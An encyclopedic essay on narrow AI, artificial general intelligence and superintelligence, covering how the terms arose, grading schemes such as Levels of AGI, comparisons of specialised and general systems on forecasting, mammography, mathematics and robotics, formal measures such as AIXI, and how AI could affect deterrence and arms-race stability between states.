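# Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence, and what they could do to the balance of power between states

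## What the terms mean and where they came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that people need intelligence to do. Researchers commonly sort these machines, real and hypothetical, by how much they can do. Narrow AI performs well on one task or a small family of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can handle, or learn to handle, roughly the full range of problems that people can. Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

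The distinction matters to governments as well as engineers. Military, economic and technological power is spread unevenly among rival states, and new inventions have shifted this strategic balance before, nuclear weapons most sharply. Whether AI shifts it again depends a good deal on the kind of AI. A program that detects submarines in sonar recordings threatens one part of a country's defences, while a machine that could replace the staff of ministries, laboratories and arms factories would affect nearly everything at once.

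### Three kinds of system

Programs that predict the shapes of proteins are a standard example of narrow AI. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association, lists them alongside translation and game-playing systems. Such a program may predict protein shapes better than any person, which would make it a superhuman narrow system, but it cannot help with other tasks, such as writing a letter in Portuguese.

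An AGI would be a single system that could keep a company's accounts, then learn an unfamiliar country's tax law, then plan a factory, without anyone rebuilding it between jobs. IEEE emphasizes this transfer of skill from one setting to another.

Superintelligence has no everyday example, but one can imagine a system that outdoes the best physicist at physics, the best diplomat at negotiation and the best general at planning a campaign. This is roughly what the philosopher Nick Bostrom meant by the word, which his 2014 book *Superintelligence* made common. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) gives his definition as an intellect well above humanity's in every practical domain, including social skill and general wisdom. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, instead defines superintelligence as more capable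 than large organisations of people. This definition is probably more useful for questions about states, because a government already has large organisations of specialists, and a machine that beat each specialist individually might not beat them all working together.

### Breadth, performance and autonomy

The terms "narrow AI", "general AI" and "superintelligence" combine properties that can vary separately. Generality, or breadth, is the range of problems a system can solve or learn to solve. Performance is how well it solves each one, and autonomy is how much it does without a person directing it.

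How well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle are separate properties. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser's Scientific American article of September 2026, gives the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs that produce text), which were barely articulate but general. Autonomy is a third property, separate from both. A thermostat runs for years without supervision but can do only one thing, while a chatbot may discuss any subject but do nothing until somebody types.

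In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a grading scheme, "Levels of AGI", that rates performance separately from generality. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces both definitions. The grades are "emerging", "competent" (the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "expert" (the 90th), "virtuoso" (the 99th) and "superhuman" (better than everyone). Each grade can apply to a narrow or a general system. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, counts as virtuoso narrow AI. The language models of 2024 reached only emerging AGI, which is a much lower grade but covers a much wider range of tasks.

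The scheme grades autonomy separately, on a scale from a tool fully under human control to an agent that acts alone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme for this explicitness but finds its percentile thresholds underspecified. A percentile depends on which people are tested and which tests are used, and the choice of tests is still tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme.

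OpenAI's definition combines all three properties. Its charter, quoted in *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This requires autonomy, performance above human level, and breadth across most paid work. A system that could do anything a person can, but only on request, would not meet this definition, though it would meet several others.

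### General ability and consciousness

Breadth, performance and autonomy describe what a machine does, not whether it understands anything or has experiences. The two are often confused, partly because people have used the phrase "strong AI" for both for decades. The philosopher John Searle used it for a claim about machine understanding, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later used it for roughly what people now call AGI.

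Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, distinguished "weak" AI, the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, from "strong" AI, the view that a computer with the right program is a mind and literally understands things. Searle did not object to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with a thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with some Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching symbols by their shapes. By following the rules, the person can answer questions in Chinese so well that nobody outside can tell the answers from a native speaker's, but the person still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this, so running a program cannot by itself amount to understanding.

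A natural objection is that the person is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of person, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in their head. They would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. Many philosophers remain unpersuaded. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle later recast the conclusion as one about consciousness, a step that the 1980 argument does not directly support.

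The answers that come out of Searle's Chinese room are as good as a native speaker's. If Searle is right, a machine could solve every problem a person can and understand none of them. For the balance of power, the machine's output matters more than whether it understands, because a rival state would face the same battle plan either way.

### How the words arose

The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College the following year. *Why Rebranding AI as “Superintelligence” is Dumb* (Tewari, 2026) recounts that McCarthy wanted to distinguish the study of reasoning and logic from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's established science of control and communication. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, and Bostrom later replaced that term with "superintelligence".

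The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Most of the paper is about hypothetical factories that would assemble weapons molecule by molecule. In a section on AI, Gubrud defines AGI as systems that match or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, can gather general knowledge and reason with it, and could serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include running a mine, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. He adds that such systems need not be "conscious" or have any other ability irrelevant to the job.

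*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for testing AI systems, quotes Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military". This small omission hides why Gubrud needed the term. Gubrud's conference abstract names AGI alongside nanotechnology as a development that could upset the stalemate between nuclear powers.

A few years later Shane Legg, a future co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term again without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on systems with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too controversial and asked friends for something better, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, dates this to "2002 or so"; Burnell and colleagues,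 including Legg, give 2001. Goertzel objected to "strong AI" because Searle had already taken it and because he thought its opposite, "weak AI", needlessly belittled programs like the chess computer Deep Blue. He also had reservations about "general", since every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

The book's definition requires some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", as well as the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when its makers built it. It leaves out Gubrud's references to war and industry and his comparison with the human brain.

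The meaning of AGI has kept changing. OpenAI's charter defined it in economic terms, and Hanna and Bender argue that definitions of AGI tend to suit the business arrangements of whoever offers them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or a machine with a soul. He thinks AGI in the older sense arrived with language models, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less reading. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president declared that AGI was here. Neither defined the term, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and with several meanings in use, their listeners could not tell exactly what they were claiming.

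Companies have meanwhile begun to favour the term "superintelligence". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Microsoft has adopted "Humanist Superintelligence" and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, increasingly prefers to name superintelligence as the goal. A US executive order of 29 September 2026, which Tewari criticises, broadens the term much further by directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The term then covers even spam filters, so readers of American official documents now have to work out from the context what sort of system is meant.

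### How today's general-purpose models are built

Developers begin with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and train it on an enormous amount of text, often with images and computer code as well. For text, the task is to predict what comes next. Doing this seemingly narrow task well takes grammar and, as Musser explains, considerable knowledge of the world. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its output, and on tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, where the training process reinforces whatever led to success. Finally, they connect it to software that lets it search the web, run code, operate a computer or call on other AI systems. A model that works through a series of such actions towards a goal is called an agent. Very roughly, the initial training provides breadth,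 the further training improves performance and the tools allow autonomy, though the stages overlap. Burnell and colleagues conclude that testers should judge the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the equipment around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

### Deterrence and strategic stability

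The strategic vocabulary comes from the Cold War. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a study for the research organisation RAND, sets out its main terms. Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from attacking by threatening to retaliate. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which any all-out nuclear attack would provoke retaliation so large that both societies would be destroyed. Geist and Lohn stress that neither superpower chose MAD as a strategy, and each hoped to escape it. MAD depends on second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Many of these weapons are on submarines and mobile launchers, which are harder to find than silos.

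Strategic stability exists when rivals have no strong incentive to provoke, strike first or race to arm. Geist and Lohn divide it by time scale. First-strike stability holds when no state can launch a surprise attack without serious fear of devastating retaliation. Crisis stability holds when a confrontation already under way, like the one over Cuba in 1962, does not push leaders into escalating. Arms-race stability holds when neither side has a military advantage it could exploit, so building faster gains little over the years. These aims conflict because the threat of huge automatic retaliation discourages surprise attacks but is very dangerous in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces to send signals and accidents become more likely.

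In his 1997 argument about crises and arms races, Gubrud wrote that an arms race is unstable if surging ahead brings a significant advantage, and stable if rivals can simply match the effort. If one side has machinery that builds copies of itself, each doubling that a rival misses puts it at a further disadvantage of roughly two to one. If the machinery doubles in time *T*, a rival that starts late by *d* falls behind by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*). Gubrud thought molecular machines might double in fifteen minutes, in which case an hour's delay would leave a rival behind by sixteen to one. Neither side could safely wait, and each would have a reason to strike before the other's lead grew.

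Nobody has built such machines, but Gubrud thought AI might lead to much the same dilemma without them. He argued that people had limited arms production in the Cold War, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. A general replacement for the human brain would remove that limit, and manufacturers could make copies that didn't need twenty years of schooling. A fully automated production system could in principle reproduce itself too, though he expected ordinary factories to do so much more slowly than molecular ones.

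That concession matters because the size of the danger depends on how fast factories, mines and power stations can grow, which intelligence alone does not determine. If automated industry doubled once a year, a month's delay would put a rival about 6 per cent behind, leaving time to notice, respond and negotiate. Writing about nanotechnology, Gubrud also doubted that any nation would ever gain a lead large enough to disarm all its rivals. He expected nations to fear such a lead anyway, and thought this fear was the most compelling reason to expect an arms race.

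## Narrow AI: what makes a system specialised

Narrow systems usually have four features. Developers choose the task before they build the system. The system takes one kind of input and produces one kind of output. It has a built-in measure of success, such as winning a game, which developers use to design or train it. Finally, mastering the task does not make the system better at anything else.

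These systems are narrow because their skills don't transfer to other tasks. General-purpose language models arguably share the other three features, since developers train them to predict text, their input and output are text, and the training process scores each prediction. But a Go program's input can describe only Go positions, while text can describe a tax return, a chess position or a broken pump.

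### Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaFold

| System | Input | Output | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | A chess position | A chess move | Winning the game |
| AlphaGo (2016) | A Go position | A Go move | Winning the game |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | A protein's chemical sequence, with those of related proteins | The position of each atom, with a confidence estimate | Closeness to the shape found by experiment |

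Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, examined about 200 million positions a second on chips that IBM had designed to generate and score chess moves. Engineers, advised by grandmasters, had worked out how much weight to give an exposed king or an advanced pawn. To play even draughts, Deep Blue would have needed new chips, new scoring rules and advice from different experts, although the idea of searching ahead would have carried over.

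This approach failed at Go because, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, nobody could write down good rules for judging a position. AlphaGo had to learn to judge positions, first from databases of human games and then by playing against itself. One neural network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning. Teaching it chess would have meant building networks for a chessboard and training them from scratch on chess games.

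AlphaFold 2 was trained on roughly 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had worked out over several decades. It can predict the shape of a protein that nobody has studied, so it generalises, but only to new examples of the same task. It can't predict whether a drug aimed at that protein would be safe. To predict how proteins fit together with DNA and drug molecules, Google DeepMind's researchers redesigned much of the network, retrained it and released the result as AlphaFold 3.

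### Hard cases

Some proposed restrictions on AI exempt narrow systems, so it matters which systems count as narrow. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, is hard to classify. DeepMind gave it only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and it became stronger than the best existing programs at all three by playing against itself. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the leading chess program, even though it examined about 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million.

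*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first proof that a program can be "general *and* strong", but only the training method is general. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network cannot play Go. The method is also limited to problems that a computer can simulate exactly, millions of times. This is possible for board games because their rules are complete, but no complete set of rules describes a company or a war.

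Another hard case is a general model confined to one job. Suppose a bank instructs a large language model to answer questions about mortgages and refuse everything else. Customers see a narrow product, but the underlying model can still write computer code or explain chemistry, and anyone who controls the instructions can put it to other uses within minutes. If the bank instead trained a much smaller model on mortgage questions alone, the model itself would be narrow.

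A practical test of narrowness is how much work people would have to do to give the system a second job. Deep Blue needed new hardware, AlphaGo needed new data and training, and AlphaZero needed a new set of rules and some days of computing. The bank's model needs a new paragraph of instructions. By this test, narrowness is a matter of degree, though retraining a system takes much more work than telling it what to do.

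### Drexler's AI services

A very large collection of narrow systems might together be able to do nearly everything. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised the molecular machines that worried Gubrud, considered this possibility at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) calls it "comprehensive AI services", where a service is a task done for somebody, such as translating a document or designing a circuit.

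Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides, lays out the argument in steps:

1. AI systems come from research and development, and what they do is perform tasks.
2. In time they will be able to perform the tasks that people do, and more.
3. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so AI can automate that too.
4. AI technology then helps to improve AI technology, and new services become quick to produce.
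5. The eventual result is a set of services that covers practically everything.

No single service in this picture has to be general. If a new crop disease appears, one service might collect photographs of infected leaves, another might train a program to recognise them, and a third might test it. Together, the services handle an unfamiliar problem by building a new specialist. Drexler therefore regards the automated development of services as a form of general intelligence. In a 2018 talk published by Effective Altruism, he said he avoided the term AGI because people take it to mean an agent. He expected agents to be one kind of product among many.

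The first difficulty is integration. Suppose a government uses separate services to plan its response to a blockade, and the fuel service assumes that a certain port is open while the military service assumes that the enemy will close it. Someone has to catch such conflicts, but leaving all the checking to people would slow the whole system down. A program that did the checking would need to handle fuel, ports and war, and would begin to look like the general system that the collection of services was supposed to make unnecessary.

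Drexler answers that broad abilities are best built by combining focused ones, and that a system can know a great deal about the world while working on a limited task. A translator does better if it knows some law and medicine. Likewise, the program that coordinates the blockade plan could have wide knowledge but be tasked only with reporting conflicts between plans. This seems a good answer to the worry that a coordinator must have ambitions of its own, though it does not show that the coordinator would be narrow. Drexler does not really need it to be, since he is mainly arguing against the idea of a single, all-purpose agent.

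A company that lets an agent run a whole project may outcompete one that assembles services and waits for approval at each stage. Some owners also want an outcome, such as more money, and do not care which services produce it. They would value an agent that can take the instruction "make a profit" and work out the rest.

Drexler replies that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions. Speed matters most in tactical choices, such as how to respond to an incoming missile. In strategy, the quality of the decision usually matters more, and a system that could make an excellent decision could instead offer its user several excellent options. Leaders also tend to like being in charge. The reply is weaker when strategic decisions must also be made quickly, because a leader with ten minutes to choose may simply accept the first option.

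Only part of what Drexler described has happened since 2019. Developers made AI broadly capable mainly by training single models on enormous amounts of varied material, which is not how he expected them to do it. But they then connected those models to search engines, calculators and other specialised programs, so the products people use are partly collections of services.

### Where specialists lead

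Hurricane forecasting is probably the clearest success for a specialised system in 2026. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. Its three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana.

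*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares DeepMind's model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. Up to 6 September, the model's predictions of where storms would go were as much as 30 per cent better at five days ahead. Its predictions of storm strength only matched the official forecasts, and an older method that combines several models and corrects their biases did better than both. The model's lead on storm tracks is more impressive because the official forecasters can consult it when making their own predictions.

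Even within weather forecasting, an AI system that is good at one task may be poor at another. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues report in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (2026) that AI weather models have become very good at predicting the paths of storms but persistently underestimate their strength. Lowry found that the European forecasting centre's AI model was worse at predicting strength than a simple estimate based on past averages. A correction introduced in August cut the model's error by a factor of three when developers tested it on the 2025 season.

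*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual. In the other, AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same. Radiologists still read every scan, so the trial measured how well they performed with AI support rather than how well AI performs alone.

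A separate study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared a specialised system's own readings with those of the first human reader. Per 1,000 women, the AI found 9.33 cancers and the human found 7.54, but the AI would also have recalled about ten more women for further tests. Whether the extra detections justify the extra recalls depends on the cost of those tests and the distress they cause.

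General models have done worse on mammograms. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (Florea, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 52 to 64 per cent of mammography questions correctly, while specialised systems exceed 80 per cent. *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (Ardakani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four general models with three radiologists on scans from 179 women. On ordinary mammograms, the radiologists were right about whether a biopsy was needed 85 to 90 per cent of the time, and the models 61 to 75 per cent. Developers have since released stronger models, so the gap may now be smaller.

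Part of the models' difficulty seems to be finding the lesion. When Ardakani and colleagues marked the lesions for them, the best two models judged the risk of cancer about as well as the radiologists, who worked without the marks. *Mammo-FM* (2025) suggests that general models miss lesions partly because they often work with images at reduced resolution, which can hide the tiny calcium deposits that are sometimes an early sign of cancer.

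GPT-5's 64 per cent and the Swedish trial's 80.5 per cent measure different things, so they don't show that the specialist won by 16 points. The Swedish figure is the share of cancers found among women attending screening, while GPT-5's is the share of correct answers on a set of questions that the researchers had balanced between categories. The share of correct answers would be a poor measure of a screening program, because only about one woman in a hundred at a screening has cancer. A program that declared everybody healthy would be about 99 per cent accurate but would find no cancers.

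### Where generalists have caught up

General language models have outscored earlier specialised systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. In 2024 two specialised DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025 general language models from DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold, working from the ordinary wording and within the contestants' time limit.

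The problems differ each year, so the scores do not measure exactly the same thing. The specialised and general systems also overlapped, since AlphaProof contained a language model and DeepMind had given its 2025 model extra training in mathematical proof. AlphaProof still had an advantage, because a computer could check its formal proofs line by line, whereas human graders had to read the general models' answers.

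General language models can perform some robot control tasks, which might seem better suited to a specialised system. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), they operated a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, then ten scored attempts in new rooms, for which it could keep its notes and code. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2, from the AI company Anthropic, in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten scored attempts at both playing a toy piano and fitting parts on a conveyor. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

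Artificial Analysis tested language models rather than programs made for robots, so its results do not show which kind is better. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot software, ranks both kinds together. In November 2026, general models held the first two places. A month earlier, *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reported that four general models beat the dedicated programs at following instructions and spatial understanding in another simulation, but one dedicated program beat all four at complicated handling, such as opening doors and pouring. One general model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly once told to use the handles.

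The leading general models may owe some of their success to specialisation. Language models control robots by writing code, so Playground checked whether their coding ability explained their scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points higher than its coding results predicted, which on Playground's scale means its odds of beating a rival were about nine times the predicted odds. Playground suspects that the companies trained their newest models specifically for robots, but its data cannot confirm this. If it is right, the robot results resemble those of the 2025 olympiad, in that a general model with some specialised training overtook systems made for the job.

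### Data, speed, cost and reliability

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a method that is best at every conceivable problem, but whether a specialised or a general system does better depends in most cases on more practical matters, including data. Specialised systems do well where there are many recorded cases with known answers, as there are for storms and mammograms. Where such records are scarce, knowledge from other areas can make up for them, which may be why general models have advanced so quickly in robotics. *Mammo-FM* takes a middle course, using one model for diagnosis, prognosis and report writing in mammography, because a separate model for each task needs its own data and often performs poorly on new patients if the dataset is small.

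Specialised systems are still much faster and cheaper than general ones. DeepMind's weather model produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on a single specialised chip, so forecasters can run 1,000 versions of a storm and look for rare but dangerous outcomes. On the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots, Playground reports that the best general model completes only one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115. Playground calculates that the time and cost could fall to 3 minutes and $12 within a year if the pace since September continues. At the slower pace of the past two years, they would improve only about 2.5-fold. Even 3 minutes per task would be far too slow for most assembly lines.

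Reliability is harder to measure than average accuracy, and people sometimes want it more. The National Hurricane Center chooses to change its forecasts gradually, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a prediction that jumps every six hours. Lowry notes that DeepMind's model jumped about before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii, although its errors were smaller overall. For robots, *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, warns that a language model may be less dependable than a well-tested controller, and that delays between its commands add to the problem.

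For many jobs, it makes sense to combine a general system with a specialised one. Before the autumn's new models appeared, researchers at Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly. The models could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to handle movement, deciding where the robot should go while the controller kept it upright.

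## General intelligence: solving arbitrary problems

A general system would have to solve problems its developers did not anticipate. Researchers have tried to build such a system since the 1950s and to define one mathematically since about 2000. Some now argue that nothing, including people, could be general in this sense.

### The General Problem Solver

*Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described the General Problem Solver, an early attempt at a program that could solve arbitrary problems, which Newell and Simon had written with Cliff Shaw. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference between them and looked for an action that would reduce it. If something blocked that action, removing the obstacle became a subgoal. For example, someone in Leeds who wants to be in Lisbon could reduce the distance by taking a flight.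 The flight requires a ticket, so buying one becomes the next goal.

This procedure, called means–ends analysis, is not specific to travel, logic or geometry, so the General Problem Solver could use it on any problem that people had written out in the right form, such as proving a theorem. But people had to specify the starting point, the goal, every permitted action and its effects. A logic textbook provides all of these, whereas a government facing a fuel shortage has no such list. It could ration petrol, release its reserves or seek a new supplier, but it can only guess at the effects, and ministers may disagree about what would count as success. Defining the problem takes much of the effort, and people had to do that before the program could start.

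Even a fully specified problem could have too many possible plans to check. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10^20 possible plans of 20 steps. Means–ends analysis narrows the search, but it works best when each step brings the goal closer, and some problems require steps that first move away from the goal.

### Rational choice

A more general theory has to cover agents that must learn the rules of their situation by acting. In this theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to them. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward, the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities.

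*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so guessing "one" has an expected reward of 50 cents, while "none" and "two" are worth 25 cents each. If each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads come up 64 per cent of the time and "two" becomes the best guess. A player who doesn't know about the bias can discover it by watching the coins.

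A rational choice can turn out badly. In another of Legg and Hutter's games, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and offers them one at a time, giving the player each note if they answer "yes". After twelve rounds, "yes" is the sensible answer, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who gives it in the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Measuring intelligence rather than luck therefore requires looking at how an agent performs across many environments.

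The time allowed also affects which agent looks better. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another earns an average of 0.2 per turn during 80 turns of exploring and then 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time limit by considering only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, however long the agent continues.

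### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Legg, who had already suggested the term AGI, and Hutter, a computer scientist, turned these ideas into a single score. Informally, it measures how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. The formula is:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
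- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
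- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weight 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) halves with each extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter chose it to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as intelligence tests already do. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but a test would mark 58 as wrong.

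Deep Blue would get a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue does poorly in the others. A crude program that only records which actions have worked would score higher, because it would gain a little reward in many environments.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had devised several years earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible description of its situation and initially gives simpler ones a higher probability. As observations come in, it lowers the probability of environments that fit them badly. Before each action, it considers every possible future in every remaining environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody has to tell it whether it is playing chess or running a waterworks, so it needs much less preparation than the General Problem Solver did.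 Someone still has to supply the reward, and for a government that means deciding what counts as a good outcome.

### Dependence on the reference machine

A toy example with three environments shows how much the weights matter. A specialist scores 1 in the first environment and 0 in the other two, while a generalist scores 0.6 in all three.

| Complexity of the environments | Weights | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
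|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 bits | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525 |
| 1, 3 and 3 bits | 0.5, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 |

The generalist wins in the first case and loses in the second, although the only change is that the second environment takes one more bit to describe.

A different reference machine can have this effect, because a program that is short in one computer language may be long in another. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, compare Lisp and Prolog. Lisp is built around lists, so a machine like Lisp would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly. A machine like Prolog, built around logical rules, would favour environments that follow such rules.

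This disagreement is limited because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has a translation program. Switching machines therefore adds at most the length of that program to an environment's complexity. But even a 10-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could change how agents rank, though they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

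Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the measure can go badly wrong with other reference machines. They imagine an environment that gives zero reward for ever if an agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and the maximum reward if it is any other. They prove that some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, so AIXI scores no more than 0.001. With another machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum.

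AIXI can also go wrong if it uses a bad machine to judge which environments are likely. Leike and Hutter construct one that makes AIXI nearly certain that it will get zero reward forever if it ever departs from a fixed routine. As long as the routine brings enough reward, AIXI sticks to it and so never discovers that this belief is false.

Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require the machine to be easy to translate into some standard machine, but somebody would have to choose the standard. Legg and Veness suggest that a complicated reference machine should resemble the real world, so that each kind of challenge would count in proportion to how often it comes up. That would probably make the score more useful, but it would mean abandoning the attempt to measure intelligence independently of any particular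 world.

### Incomputability and cost

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate the exact score. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment means ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those run for ever, and no general method can identify which.

Legg and Veness therefore built an approximation. They generated random programs in a tiny computer language, treated each program as an environment, and averaged the rewards that an agent earned. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. The test works for simple learning programs, but short random programs mostly produce small abstract puzzles, so a high score would be little evidence that an agent could run a tax office.

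The measure also ignores how much computation a system uses. A gigantic table of prepared answers would score as well as a program that worked them out. Legg and Hutter accept this, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. This seems right about the ordinary meaning of "intelligence", but states would care about running costs. If two countries have equally intelligent systems and one country's system costs a thousand times as much to run, the other country can run far more copies on the same budget. AIXI is the extreme case, since no real computer could carry out its calculations.

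### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks. He means efficiency in learning rather than in computing. The calculation accounts for the system's priors (what it had built in at the start), its experience (how much practice or data it received) and how far the new situations differ from those it practised on. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) roughly expresses this as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required.

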